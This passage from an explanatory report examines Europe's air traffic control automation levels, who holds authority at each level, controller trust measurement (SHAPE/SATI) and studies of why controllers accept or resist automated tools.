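At level 1, the computer also shows which options would work. It might mark 33,000 feet as safe and 34,000 feet as unsafe, or list a few alternatives, such as staying at 32,000 feet or turning. The controller chooses one and sends it. Maastricht's clearance menu already does a little of this.

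At level 2, the computer proposes only the solution it calculates to be best, 33,000 feet. The controller can accept this or replace it, perhaps by keeping the flight at 32,000 feet. The computer then sends the clearance "when due and if safe".

At level 2, the controller may approve the climb several minutes before it is due to start. If a third aircraft takes 33,000 feet in the meantime, the computer is supposed to hold the clearance back. This is sensible, but it means that the controller's approval is necessary but not sufficient. SESAR 3 JU still rates the controller's authority at level 2 as full. Its definition doesn't specify whether the computer has to notify the controller when it holds a clearance back. Without a notification, the controller may believe that the problem is solved.

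At level 3, the computer selects 33,000 feet and sends the clearance without waiting for approval. The controller supervises and can override or improve the decision. The aircraft may receive the same clearance at the same moment as at level 2, but at level 2 the controller has to approve it first. The move from level 2 to level 3 is therefore a change from management by consent to management by exception, and the controller's authority falls from full to partial.

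The override is more useful if the computer displays its plan for a while before sending the clearance. Without that delay, the controller can only correct a bad clearance after it has been sent. Designs with and without the delay would both count as level 3.

At level 4, if the situation is within the predefined scope, the computer stops the climb at 33,000 feet and later clears the flight to 34,000 feet. It does both without telling the controller, who might never learn that there was a conflict. In the LOAT, this moves the decision from C4, where the system informs the person, to C5, where it does so only on request, or C6, where it does not inform them at all.

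If the crew of the descending aircraft reports a technical problem and can't hold its level, and this is outside the automation's scope, the computer prompts the controller to supervise. The controller then has to understand two aircraft, a conflict and a half-finished solution, all of which may be new to them.

### From decision-maker to safeguarder

SESAR 3 JU's *Automation roadmap*, the online version of the Master Plan's automation appendix, names a human role for each level from 1 to 4.

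The enhanced decision-maker, at level 1, does what controllers do now but can see all the feasible options. The director, at level 2, evaluates the computer's solution and improves it where necessary. Directors have the final say but no longer do the calculations behind the decision, so the value of their approval depends on how well they can check the computer's solution in the time available.

At level 3, supervisors can override the computer. They also decide which tasks and situations it will manage and which they will keep, although the level's definition does not mention this power. SESAR 3 JU gives the example of a controller who decides which aircraft the automation should guide. A controller who expects trouble from a particular flight can therefore handle it from the start, instead of having to watch for the computer to make a mistake.

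SESAR 3 JU illustrates the supervisor's override with only one kind of case, in which the controller has some operational understanding that the automation lacks. For instance, a controller may know from a phone call that the next centre can't accept any more flights at 34,000 feet. The automation could also have all the information and still make a bad decision. The general definition of level 3 covers this case too, since it lets the controller override any decision that seems inappropriate. But the controller's task is harder here, because spotting a bad decision requires an independent judgement of the traffic rather than just remembering a phone call.

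The safeguarder role at level 4 is less clear. The role description says the system operates "fully autonomously under the supervision of the human", but the level definition says the computer works silently within its scope and requests supervision only outside it. The computer would not need to request supervision from a controller who was already supervising, so under the level definition the role is closer to being on call.

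The two readings lead to different jobs. A controller who supervises continuously needs a display of what the computer is doing, enough time to follow it and a limit on the number of flights. A controller on call could look after other traffic or a much larger area, but would need a good way to catch up when called in to help.

SESAR 3 JU expects controllers to cover wider areas. Controllers are now qualified for particular sectors, but under the plan their competence would depend on their ability to operate the system. This would require changes to controller licences and system certification. SESAR 3 JU also writes that people become "system components" and share responsibility for safety and efficiency with the automation.

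The phrase "share responsibility" is puzzling when one of the parties is a computer, which can do part of the work but can't lose a licence or answer to a court. If the controller is to carry less legal responsibility, some other person or organisation, such as the manufacturer or the control centre, has to carry more, and the roadmap does not name one.

### What "predefined scope" leaves undecided

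At level 4, the computer decides and acts silently within the predefined scope. It prompts the controller to supervise when a situation falls outside that scope. Any intervention by the controller returns the system to level 3.

A scope could be a list of flights, a type of task, a piece of airspace or a set of conditions such as light traffic and good weather. SESAR 3 JU refers to handling *flights* within a scope, but also to *tasks* and *situations* that become too complex. The same conflict can fall within one kind of scope and outside another. If the scope is a list of flights and only the climbing aircraft is on it, the computer could move that aircraft out of the way or leave the whole conflict to the controller.

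The scope must also extend beyond normal operations. SESAR 3 JU's *Key transformation levers* describes a system that is fully automated for certain phases of flight and can handle both normal and abnormal situations. In the same passage, people act flexibly, "especially in non-nominal situations". These statements could both be true if the computer handles the abnormal situations its designers foresaw and people handle the others. But then the scope depends on what the designers foresaw, and controllers would have to know this to anticipate when the computer will prompt them to help.

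It is also unclear who sets the scope. "Predefined" suggests that someone sets it before the shift begins, and the description of the safeguarder mentions the system's "allocated operational design parameters", which the manufacturer seems likely to set. But a control centre could choose a narrower scope than the manufacturer allows, and a regulator could require one. At level 3 the controller decides which aircraft the automation guides, so it would be natural for the controller to keep some of that power at level 4. Whoever sets the scope has a great deal of authority, because everything within it happens without anyone's approval. SESAR 3 JU rates the controller's authority as limited, and how limited it is depends largely on the scope chosen.

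Stayton and Stilgoe wanted descriptions of the conditions under which an automated system can operate. The 2025 edition partly meets this request by making such conditions part of level 4, but it does not yet specify them. A system that handles three overflights at night and one that handles nearly all the traffic over Belgium could both be at level 4.

### Who sends the system back to level 3

There are two ways for the controller to become involved again, and they work quite differently.

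At level 4, the computer may itself detect that it has reached its limits. Under the definition of level 4, it requests supervision if it is outside its scope. Under the description of the safeguarder, it "suggests" a move to level 3 or lower when it is at risk of leaving its scope. The second version is safer because it gives the controller some warning, but the controller could decline the suggestion or fail to notice it. Neither version specifies what the computer does if nobody answers. It could carry on outside its scope, or fall back on a cautious default such as keeping every aircraft at its present altitude, which might itself cause conflicts.

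Both versions also depend on the computer to detect the problem. If it receives a wrong altitude for an aircraft, it may calculate that the situation is normal and within its scope, and an on-call controller would have no reason to look. SESAR 3 JU plans to track the system's performance with metrics and look for early signs of degradation. This should catch predictions that get worse over weeks, but it is less likely to catch a single bad input before two aircraft meet.

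The other way back to level 3 is for the controller to intervene, and any intervention triggers the return. This prevents the computer from silently controlling an aircraft while a controller is also giving it clearances. But the effect on workload depends on whether the rule applies to one flight or the whole sector. For example, a sector might have 20 flights, 15 of them under silent control, when the pilot of one of those 15 asks for a shortcut and the controller grants it. The controller then has one more aircraft to supervise if only that flight returns to level 3, but 15 more if the whole sector does. In the second case, controllers might become reluctant to intervene at all.

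At level 3, the computer still makes each decision and carries it out unless the controller stops it. A controller who steps in because they distrust the computer's handling of a flight therefore gets only the right to overrule its next decision. To take the flight over completely, the controller would have to use the supervisor's power to choose which aircraft the automation guides, or move the system down to level 2 or below. The rule on intervention specifies only level 3, although the suggestion to the safeguarder allows "level 3 or lower".

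De Rooij distinguishes two strategies for increasing automation. A function-based strategy raises the level step by step for all flights. A constraint-based strategy gives a limited set of flights a higher level than the rest, and the set can grow. De Rooij favours more use of the constraint-based strategy, partly because it avoids mixed authority over individual flights by assigning each one to either the controller or the computer. Maastricht is developing a shared airspace on this principle.

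The lower part of the Master Plan scale seems to follow a function-based strategy, while the predefined scope at level 4 seems constraint-based. The return to level 3 mixes the two. After an intervention, a flight that the computer handled alone comes under the controller's watch, but the computer still makes the decisions. This is the mixed authority that the constraint-based strategy was meant to avoid. De Rooij concludes that combining the strategies may produce good teamwork, so the mix isn't necessarily a mistake. But it introduces an awkward arrangement when something has already gone wrong, or when the controller thinks it has.

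The rules also cover only moves to a lower level. A system that has gone back to level 3 presumably returns to level 4 at some point, and either the controller or the computer could make the switch. If the computer switches back as soon as the situation is within its scope, a controller might believe they are still supervising flights that have gone silent again.

### Level 0 in 2030, level 4 by 2045

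SESAR 3 JU plans for European air traffic management to operate at level 0 by 2030, level 2 by 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, level 4 by 2045. Outside the predefined scope, it would still use lower levels in 2045. The roadmap doesn't name the phases of flight.

At the starting point in 2025, controllers had limited tool support for detecting and resolving conflicts, and they gave most clearances by voice. En-route centres could send simple clearances by data link, but pilots couldn't load them directly into the aircraft's systems.

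Level 2 needs more than this, because a computer can hardly carry out a controller's decision if the controller has to speak it over the radio. *Intro to European TBO roadmap* (Nunez, 2026), a SESAR presentation on managing flights by their planned paths, lists data link clearances among the changes planned for 2025 to 2035. These clearances will contain several elements, and the crew will be able to load them at the push of a button. Aircraft are also beginning to send their predicted paths to the ground, which should help computers to predict conflicts. In February 2026 only Maastricht was using these predictions operationally, but from 2028 all new aircraft will have to be able to send them.

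It is less certain that the tools planned for 2035 will reach level 2. SESAR 3 JU lists new ways of organising sector teams, automatic speech recognition, user profiles, attention guidance, and path prediction that supports the early detection and resolution of conflicts. Most of these would help controllers without proposing a solution, whereas level 2 by definition requires a computer that proposes the best solution and then carries it out. The plan's objectives for 2035 also include improved conflict resolution, on which level 2 mainly depends. De Rooij found no such tool in operational use in 2025, so Europe has about ten years to put one into general use.

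In a draft of SESAR 3 JU's *European ATM Master Plan*, work on future platforms "designed for automation level 4" was to make significant progress by 2030. The final edition lowered this ambition to platforms for "level 2 and above". The 2045 target stayed the same, so either the work after 2030 has to go faster or the draft had allowed more time than needed. The draft listed a lack of time and resources to finish the development work by 2030 among the main risks, because the plan had become more ambitious. Expectations for AI rose, from only marginal use by 2030 in the draft to "progressive introduction" in the final text, including in support of air traffic control.

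In February 2026, Nunez still presented the plan as adopted in December 2024, with the same three horizons, and described a 2045 in which computers issue routine clearances and send them to aircraft automatically. Controllers would handle the tasks where human abilities add something. The level 2 date is a commitment to deploy the plan's priorities, but the level 4 date depends on research that SESAR has yet to finish. De Rooij's thesis cautiously supports that kind of target, concluding that fully autonomous air traffic control will not arrive in the short term but that high levels of automation look generally feasible for a limited set of flights.

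Levels 1 and 3 have no target year. Skipping level 1 may do little harm, since a controller who can accept or replace one proposed solution could also choose among several. Level 3 matters more, because it is the first level at which the computer acts without approval, and a level 4 system drops to it whenever a controller intervenes. By 2045, level 3 therefore has to work wherever level 4 does, with controllers trained for it and able to switch to it at short notice.

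## Trust: what SHAPE asked controllers and what they answered

The Master Plan's dates are based on the assumption that controllers will rely on new tools once control centres install them. Eurocontrol already had reason to doubt this in the 1990s. In PD/1, a large simulation of future air traffic control, planning controllers had a tool that sometimes led them to plan a climb in front of another aircraft. The plans were safe, but the executive controllers didn't trust them and watched the two aircraft carefully, expecting them to come too close. The trial did not show the expected gain in capacity, and its report gave controllers' mistrust of the tools as one of the reasons.

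In 2000 Eurocontrol began SHAPE, short for Solutions for Human-Automation Partnerships in European ATM (air traffic management). Experience in cockpits had shown that automation could contribute to accidents if designers neglected the people using it. SHAPE identified seven factors that affect whether automation suits controllers: trust, awareness of the traffic, teamwork, changes in the skills they need, recovery from system failures, workload, and age, since a tool may not suit older and younger controllers equally well. The project produced questionnaires on trust, awareness, teamwork and workload.

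Eurocontrol gave the work on trust to Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, later QinetiQ, and published it in May 2003 as three volumes under the main title *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) reviewed earlier research, Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) developed a questionnaire and tried it out on controllers, and Kelly (2003) wrote a short list of principles for people who build and introduce new systems.

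### Willing to act

Kelly and colleagues started from Madsen and Gregor's 2000 definition of trust in artificially intelligent decision aids. It says that people who trust an aid are confident in it and willing to act on its recommendations, actions and decisions. SHAPE widened this to any computer-based tool. Goillau and colleagues defined trust as the extent to which a user is willing to act on a tool's information, recommendations, actions and decisions. They added "information" because short-term conflict alert and medium-term conflict detection make no recommendations. They left out confidence in the tool, which the controllers in their trials later insisted was different from trust.

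The definition can cover every level of the Master Plan scale, but "willing to act" means different things at different levels. Controllers show trust in a conflict alert by giving a clearance, and in a computer that sends its own clearances by not intervening.

The review lists twelve dimensions of trust, some of which come from research on trust between people. In 1985 Rempel, Holmes and Zanna described trust in close relationships as growing in stages, from finding the other person's behaviour predictable, to judging them dependable, to having faith in them in situations that haven't happened yet. Muir applied this model to people operating simulated industrial plant and found that they used "trust" mostly to mean competence, the expectation that a machine would do its job properly. Thomas Sheridan, one of the two engineers behind the ten levels of 1978, contributed attributes such as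 robustness, familiarity and understandability. Lee and Moray showed that self-confidence also matters, because operators who think highly of their own skill often prefer manual control and may leave a tool unused even though they trust it.

### Trust that matches the tool

Controllers' trust in a tool should match its reliability. Kelly is emphatic that training shouldn't aim to "make the controllers trust the system", and if a tool is unreliable, good training should lower their trust in it. Controllers may miss errors if they trust an unreliable tool, and they waste effort if they distrust a reliable one, as the executive controllers in PD/1 did when they watched safe climbs.

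This makes a trust score hard to interpret by itself. If controllers give a tool 40%, it may be a bad tool, or a good one that they haven't used for long enough. Project staff also have to know how reliable the tool is before they can decide whether to change it or give controllers more training time.

A controller who misses a fault doesn't necessarily trust the system too much, either. The psychologist Neville Moray, whose experiments supplied much of the research that SHAPE drew on, argued that it is rational to check a very reliable system less often, and that even the best possible checking schedule will miss some faults. He therefore wanted designers to pay attention to alarms, which have to be more reliable than the systems they monitor.

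### How SATI works

Goillau and colleagues designed the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI), a questionnaire, for simulations in which controllers work realistic traffic for several days. Each morning, controllers mark their trust in the whole simulated system on a line from 0% ("no trust") to 100% ("complete trust"). They also write down what would have to change for them to trust it more, and whether they would use the tools with live traffic.

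After the day's runs, they rate a tool from −5 to +5 on seven factors:

- reliability, the share of time it is working
- accuracy, whether the data it displays are correct
- understanding of its behaviour
- faith in it in unknown situations
- liking
- familiarity, meaning how easy and natural it is to use
- robustness, how well it recovers from errors

The controllers then rank the seven factors by importance, from 1 to 7. On five more scales, from 0% to 100%, they rate their trust in the tool, the simulated system, their team colleagues, other people such as pilots, and themselves. Goillau and colleagues included these scales because they suspected that trust in a control room is spread over people and equipment. A controller might work happily with a poor tool because the colleague in the next seat is good. Finally, the controllers rate their overall trust again and explain any change since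 the morning.

The index produces a set of separate scores rather than a single number. Project staff can see from the two overall scores alone whether trust rose or fell during the day, and can use the other scores to look for the reason.

### Four controllers, then twenty

Goillau and colleagues tried SATI in two simulations at Eurocontrol's experimental centre in Brétigny, near Paris, in late 2000. They were testing the questionnaire, not the tools, and changed it between the simulations.

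CORA1 simulated the airspace around Reims on three days in November, with two Irish and two Romanian controllers. CORA stands for Conflict Resolution Assistant, but at this first stage the tools mostly helped controllers detect and manage conflicts. All four controllers completed the questionnaire, although they had trouble ranking the seven factors and thought accuracy and reliability were the same thing.

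FRAP5, part of a project on letting aircraft fly more direct routes, followed on 11 to 13 December with twenty controllers from Scandinavia and Germany. They worked without the new tools on the first day and with medium-term conflict detection on the second. Technical problems in the simulation the week before undermined this comparison, because trust was already very low when SATI was introduced. The average scores stayed low. Goillau and colleagues take this as a sign that SATI responds to unreliability. That interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak because they had no scores from when the simulation was working well.

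Some of the FRAP5 controllers didn't use the conflict detection tool because they thought it was unreliable, and others because they didn't find it helpful. How often controllers use a tool is therefore a poor measure of their trust in it.

### Yes-or-no trust and graded confidence

The FRAP5 controllers completed all the scales but then objected that they either trusted a tool or didn't, and that a "57% trust level" was meaningless to them. Their confidence did vary, so they had answered as if the questions were about confidence.

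Controllers wouldn't use a tool they didn't trust, and they would use a trusted one if their confidence in it for the situation at hand was above a level they had learned from experience. For example, a controller might trust a conflict detection tool and use it for aircraft in level flight, but ignore it for two aircraft climbing through changing winds.

This contradicted most of the research that Kelly and colleagues had reviewed. Muir and Moray had concluded in 1996 that trust could lie anywhere between none and total. In other experiments, Lee and Moray had people rate their trust in a simulated plant from 1 to 10. Their equation for predicting when operators would take manual control accounted for over 80% of the variance in some cases, which suggests that the ratings were meaningful. But these were laboratory studies of industrial plant, and Goillau and colleagues suggest they may be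 less relevant to air traffic control.

Part of the disagreement is about words, since what the researchers called "trust" seems to be what the controllers called "confidence". Moray suggested how the two might fit together. Something that varies continuously can work like a switch once it passes a threshold, so a controller's confidence could change gradually while the decision to use the tool changes from no to yes.

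The same average trust score can hide differences in how many controllers will use a tool. Suppose ten controllers give a tool an average of 60%. If all ten trust it at 60% and that is enough for them, they will all use it. If six trust it at 100% and four at zero, those four won't use it.

On the third day of FRAP5, Goillau and colleagues asked the controllers about trust in a supplementary questionnaire. 78% agreed with "I either trust, or I do not trust, ATC [air traffic control] automation", and 78% also agreed that they had various degrees of confidence in it. Two of the twenty controllers probably skipped these questions, because 78% fits 14 out of 18 but no whole number out of twenty. If so, four of the 18 rejected the idea that trust is yes-or-no, and as few as ten may have agreed with both statements.

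The controllers had also spent two days discussing trust with the researchers, who then wrote the statements in response to what they had heard, so high agreement was likely. Two former British controllers, whom the researchers consulted separately, provide better support because they also saw trust as yes-or-no. Both worked in English, which makes it less likely that the FRAP5 result was only a problem of translation. Translation could have been the problem because some European languages do not distinguish "trust" from "confidence". Goillau and colleagues give French *confiance* as an example.

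However, the FRAP5 controllers admitted that they monitored some colleagues, pilots and systems more closely than others. If people monitor what they don't fully trust, the controllers' trust seems to come in degrees, though they would presumably call it confidence.

Goillau and colleagues then drafted version 0.3 of SATI. Controllers would answer yes or no when asked if they were prepared to trust the system, and rate their confidence from 0% to 100%. They would rate each tool on a separate sheet, because otherwise the least trusted tool tended to lower the score for the whole system. The new version had a question about usefulness but dropped the questions about robustness and faith. The former controllers had found robustness too similar to reliability. They also thought that nobody could answer the question about faith, which concerned situations new to the tool, and that air traffic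 control had no place for faith in the unknown.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

The supplementary questionnaire also covered how reliable controllers needed automation to be. Of the respondents, 56% agreed that there was a minimum level of trust for using automation, and they put it at 99.95% to 100%. The other 44% couldn't define such a level. When asked how often a failure would be acceptable, controllers answered "never" or once a year. Per interaction with the tool, they answered "never" or once in 100,000.

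These strict-sounding answers differ widely. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool handles 1,000 interactions every day of the year, and that 99.95% means the share that go right.

| Answer | Failures at 1,000 interactions a day | Reliability per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | One every two days, or about 183 a year | 99.95% |
| One in 100,000 interactions | One every 100 days, or about 3.7 a year | 99.999% |
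| Once a year | One a year | About 99.9997% |
| Never | None | 100% |

The 99.95% answer allows fifty times as many failures as one in 100,000 interactions. At about 1,000 interactions a day, it also allows about 180 times as many as one failure a year. One failure in 100,000 is stricter than one a year only if the tool handles fewer than about 274 interactions a day.

The controllers may have been thinking of outages rather than errors in a tool's output. SATI defines reliability as the share of time that a tool is operational, and 0.05% of a year is a little under four and a half hours. A system that broke down once a year for an afternoon could therefore satisfy both the 99.95% and the once-a-year answers. The difference matters to engineers because preventing long outages and preventing wrong output require different designs.

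The form also shaped the results. Controllers circled their acceptable failure rates on a list, and "once per year" and "1 in 100,000" were the strictest choices after "never". A controller whose limit was one in a million had to write it in under "other". The answers show that controllers wanted the strict end of the scale but are poor evidence for any particular number.

Moray doubted that the controllers' limits came from experience and wanted to ask them how many failures they had had in the previous month. There is some reason for this doubt, because controllers didn't want to give up short-term conflict alert despite its well-known imperfections. Kelly writes that a false alarm rate of a few per cent is acceptable for this tool if it never misses a real close conflict. That rate would fail the 99.95% test if false alarms counted as failures, so either the controllers didn't count them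 or they tolerate more failures in practice than they said they would.

### One missed head-on conflict

Controllers cared more about the kind of failure than the number of failures. They said they could go on trusting a tool that missed complex conflicts, such as two aircraft merging, but would stop trusting one that missed even a single head-on conflict.

Goillau and colleagues don't explain this, but the way controllers work suggests a reason. Two aircraft at the same level on opposite tracks are among the easiest conflicts to see, because the controller doesn't have to judge a shallow angle or compare speeds. If a tool misses such a conflict, the cause could be almost anything, perhaps an aircraft missing from its data or a wrong altitude, and the controller can't tell which of its other results are sound. They then have to check every pair themselves, so the tool adds to their work.

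A missed merging conflict is easier to accept because the controller can guess why it happened. A small error in the predicted wind or speed can decide whether two merging aircraft come too close. The controller can watch merging pairs and leave the easy ones to the tool. The former British controllers similarly said that controllers work around equipment that fails visibly, but that a hidden fault is far more dangerous because nobody knows to compensate for it.

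The consequences of a miss may also matter. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots close 15 nautical miles a minute, which leaves very little time if a tool misses the conflict. In a small simulation by Masalonis and colleagues in 1998, controllers trusted an automated aid less after it missed a conflict than after it gave a false alarm, and the researchers attributed this to the greater consequences of a miss. But a missed merging conflict can also end in a collision, so consequences can't be the whole explanation.

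Designers therefore need more than an overall detection rate. A tool that finds 99.9% of conflicts could lose controllers' trust if it misses an obvious one, while a tool with a lower rate might keep their trust if it misses only hard ones.

It is less clear how long a loss of trust lasts. A controller in an earlier European study thought that a tool would never be trustworthy again once it had failed. A FRAP5 controller thought that all systems fail from time to time and that trust then returns immediately to its previous level. Kelly overstates the evidence in writing that experiments "conclusively" show that distrust is harder to change than trust. Kelly and colleagues' own review describes an experiment in which faults reduced trust abruptly and good performance afterwards restored it. In Lee and Moray's model, only the one or two most recent experiences affected trust during a session.

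### What a judge would ask

One FRAP5 controller said that controllers demanded near-perfect tools because they could be held personally liable. They needed to rely on their tools to protect their jobs as well as the aircraft. After an accident, "a judge would ask why we used and relied on a tool" that they didn't trust, and controllers who knew that the tool didn't work should have said so.

This may also help explain why controllers treat trust as yes-or-no. They can feel 70% confident in a prediction, but they must either act on it or not, and they would have to defend that decision in court.

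The failure rates are also hard to take at face value. The two former controllers considered questions about acceptable failure rates meaningless and impossible to answer, because any answer other than "never" would endorse a system that may fail. Controllers may therefore answer "never" because it is the safest answer, even if they would keep using a tool that sometimes failed.

Controllers worried about liability even though the tools in these trials only gave information and left every decision to them. At level 3 of the Master Plan scale, controllers could no longer show distrust by leaving the tool unused, because the computer would send its clearances anyway. They would have to override it or take flights away from it, and after an accident a judge might ask why they hadn't. The controllers in CORA1 and FRAP5 never had to make that choice, so their answers are at best indirect evidence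 about automation that acts by itself.

The simulations had other limits. No real aircraft could collide, and controllers may rely on a tool in a simulator that they would refuse to use with live traffic. Moray disagreed, having found no difference between the way British military controllers worked with simulated and with real aircraft. The trials also lasted only a few days, whereas controllers would use an operational tool for years. Goillau and colleagues call their results a snapshot and advise interpreting them with caution.

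### Did anyone validate SATI?

When they published SATI, Goillau and colleagues hadn't compared its scores with objective measures such as how much traffic a controller handled or how often they opened a tool's window. CORA1 had too few controllers for this, and FRAP5 had too many technical problems. The researchers recommended making the comparison in a large and reliable simulation. Version 0.3 of SATI was still untested.

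Eurocontrol revised the SHAPE questionnaires in 2007. According to its SKYbrary article *SHAPE*, it wanted to make them easier to use, improve their psychometric properties (how well they measure what they should) and give better guidance on analysing the data.

In *Trust Observations in Validation Exercises* (2011), Amato, Felici and colleagues reported on controllers who had worked in simulated sectors under three conditions. Controllers followed current practice in the first, could follow a new tool's advice flexibly in the second, and had to follow its advice more closely in the third. The researchers used an adapted version of SATI with scores from 0 to 6 and six items: utility, reliability, accuracy, understanding, robustness and confidence. This version treated confidence as part of trust, although the FRAP5 controllers had wanted to keep the two separate.

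Controllers trusted current practice most and the strict version of the tool least, and the differences in median scores were statistically significant. Over successive runs, trust in the flexible version rose and trust in the strict version fell. With the strict version, controllers in the sector that sequenced flights also spent considerably more time talking to other sectors, apparently to get around the tool's limitations.

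This is better evidence than Goillau and colleagues had, because both the trust scores and an independent measure changed with the system. But Amato and colleagues found no clear relationship between trust and workload, teamwork or awareness of the traffic. Controllers also found the strict version unworkable, so their low scores may reflect dislike of the procedure as much as distrust of the tool. Save, who also worked on this study, described the same preference for looser advice among controllers using arrival managers. Without figures for how often the tool's advice was correct, the scores can't show whether controllers trusted it too little, too much or about the right amount.

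*Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment* takes a different existing trust scale and fits it to controllers' work. It argues that properly assessing how people and automation work together requires a reliable measure of trust. Such scales need careful wording. SHAPE had decided against using one by Jian, Bisantz and Drury because words like "deceptive" and "underhanded" might give controllers suspicions they didn't have before.

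### Principles for earning trust

Kelly's list has 22 principles, arranged by the stages of introducing a system. No control centre has to follow them. Kelly based them on research, experience with simulations, and visits in late 2000 to a new control centre in Rome and to centres under development in Malmö and Stockholm.

A substantial and representative group of future users should take part in development. In Rome, 20% of the controllers took part. A group chosen only for availability may not be representative, and approach controllers may distrust a system that only area controllers helped to design. Involving controllers also corrects managers' assumptions. In a Dutch survey that Kelly and colleagues cite, managers tended to expect controllers to distrust new technology, but over 60% of controllers rejected the statement that they did.

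The system should work reliably before anyone evaluates it with controllers. In FRAP5, a week of faults had damaged trust before the researchers could measure it. Designers should also keep misses as rare as possible, and a conflict detection tool must never miss a conflict that the controller can plainly see. But greater sensitivity usually causes more false alarms, which also reduce trust, so designers have to balance misses against false alarms.

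Controllers then need to learn when and why a tool makes errors. This helps build trust because people who know a tool's weak points can compensate for them and rely on it elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues cite experiments in which students performed better with an automated aid after learning when it was likely to fail. Simulator training should include breakdowns and recovery, and instructors should test whether controllers understand the tool. If a badly designed display prevents them from understanding it, the developers have to fix the display. Kelly recommends that controllers do much of the teaching, because their colleagues are more likely to believe them than a software engineer.

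Before live use, a new system runs in shadow mode, processing real traffic while controllers still work with the old one. Rome then used its new system at night, at first from 11 pm to 4 am and later from 8 pm. People learn less well at night, but there were fewer aircraft to handle. Training and transition in Rome took eight months. Kelly advises introducing a system before traffic reaches the limit of the old one, since busy controllers fall back on familiar routines. This is hard because centres usually buy new systems when they are running out of capacity.

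The advice is sensible, but it is hard to tell how much each part contributes, because Kelly gives no trust scores from Rome and the centre did many of these things at once. Kelly leaves some choices open. Keeping parts of the old system can reassure controllers that they have something to fall back on, but some centres may prefer to remove it so that everyone has to make the new one work. Rome kept its old system as a backup at first, but the controllers never went back to it.

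## Acceptance: which automation controllers will use

Controllers can trust a tool and still not use it. Some of the FRAP5 controllers ignored medium-term conflict detection because it didn't help them, and making it more reliable would not have changed that. People who introduce new tools therefore ask about acceptance as well as trust. But researchers use "acceptance" in several senses, and a tool can be accepted in one sense but not in another.

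### Liking a tool, using it and agreeing with it

A study of acceptance may measure a favourable attitude towards a tool, the intention to use it, actual use, or agreement with a particular piece of advice. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis on controllers and automated advice, describes a widely used model of the first three. In this model, people's beliefs about how useful a technology is and how easy it is to use shape their attitude towards it and their willingness to use it, which in turn determine whether they use it.

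Agreement with a tool's advice fits less easily into this chain. A controller can reject one suggestion and keep using the tool, or accept a suggestion while thinking it poor. Westin notes that nobody has yet shown that people who accept more of a system's advice also accept the system as a whole.

Controllers felt that the American conflict detection aid URET was too slow, because its warnings often came after they had found the conflict themselves. A controller can trust such warnings without needing them. Controllers did use URET, but mainly to replace paper flight strips and to amend routes, which its designers hadn't intended, so a log of how often they opened it would have wrongly suggested that it was succeeding as a conflict detection aid.

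Use is also weak evidence of acceptance when a control centre makes a tool compulsory. At level 3 of the Master Plan scale, researchers would have to count overrides instead, but a controller who doesn't override a decision may not have noticed it.

### What twenty controllers liked about their work

A Eurocontrol literature review in 2000 described controllers as very selective about computer assistance. In 2001, Hilburn and Flynn published a study of controllers' and managers' attitudes to automation, and identified acceptance as one of the industry's largest challenges. In *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) cite both and try to find out what controllers look for in automation.

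Bekier and colleagues interviewed twenty controllers, with an average of 15 years' experience, from one European air traffic control provider. Most gave more than one answer, so the percentages are shares of answers. Of 39 answers about the most motivating parts of the job, 38.5% were about radar work, including conflict detection and resolution, and 23.1% were about the challenge. The most common complaint was having no traffic, at 37.5% of 24 answers. They conclude that controllers would more readily give up routine coordination and the handling of flight data than conflict resolution.

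This is awkward for the Master Plan. At level 2, controllers would keep their authority but lose much of the work they enjoy, because a computer would solve the conflicts.

In the interviews, controllers also described problems with the tools they already had. Of their 31 answers, 45.1% concerned difficulty of use, 35.5% how well the tools suited their purpose, and 19.4% quality, such as inaccuracy or false alarms. The small share for quality seems to conflict with the SHAPE trials, where controllers demanded near-perfect reliability. Bekier and colleagues suggest that controllers almost take reliability for granted. This is plausible for tools in live use, which, unlike the prototypes in those trials, have had their worst faults removed.

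All twenty controllers said that automation could not do their core tasks better than people. Bekier and colleagues admit that the question was leading, and the answers date from 2011. In a later questionnaire study, *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety* (2021), controllers expected more automation to improve safety as long as it worked as intended. They feared losing their skills and awareness of the traffic if their job became monitoring a system and taking over when it failed. They disliked the role that the Master Plan gives controllers at its higher levels of automation, but they were not against automation in general.

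### A tipping point at the decision

In the doctoral thesis *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier looked for the level of automation at which controllers begin to resist. In an online survey about fictitious decision-making tools, controllers stopped being willing to use the tools when the decision was no longer theirs, which Bekier calls the tipping point. Trust and job satisfaction, which earlier research had treated as the main predictors of acceptance, explained only 4% to 7% of the differences in controllers' willingness.

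The tipping point fits the Master Plan's scale better than the LOAT, because on the Master Plan's scale it falls exactly between levels 2 and 3. In the LOAT, it corresponds to C4 only when combined with D5 or higher, because C4 alone also covers advice that the controller can decline.

If the tipping point holds for real tools, Europe's 2035 target is just below it and its 2045 target is well above it. However, the controllers were judging tools that didn't exist, so the survey measured intention, not use. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure*, Bekier and Molesworth (2017) trained forty people on a computer-based air traffic control programme and had them do one exercise with automation and one without. After the exercise with automation, the participants were less willing to accept high levels of it, although people often assume that experience makes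 users more willing. Years of good service might have a different effect from one short exercise, but the result is a reason not to expect a demonstration to win people over.

Bekier also tested people who were not controllers and found the tipping point at the same level. They had no profession to protect, so controllers' resistance at this point is probably not just a defence of their jobs. In the same experiment, the factors identified in the interviews (ease of use, suitability and quality) did little to predict acceptance among non-controllers. Whether they predict it among controllers is still unknown, because the twenty interviews could not measure their effect.

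### Automation that controllers don't notice

The EU-funded ERASMUS project went well past the tipping point and met little resistance. Its system looked more than 15 minutes ahead and removed conflicts by changing aircraft speeds slightly, within a range of 10%, so that controllers would hardly notice. It reduced unresolved conflicts by up to 80%, although it could not prevent every type. *Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2011) reports that controllers didn't mind being unaware of the changes, and that half of them questioned whether they needed access to the system's logic.

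Westin and colleagues question the point of asking whether controllers accept automation they can't perceive. The question matters for level 4 of the Master Plan scale, where the computer makes decisions silently. ERASMUS suggests that controllers may not mind this, but its silent decisions were speed changes, which controllers seldom use at high altitude. Controllers still decided on turns and changes of level. At level 4 the computer would make those decisions too, for every flight within its scope.

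### Replaying controllers' own solutions

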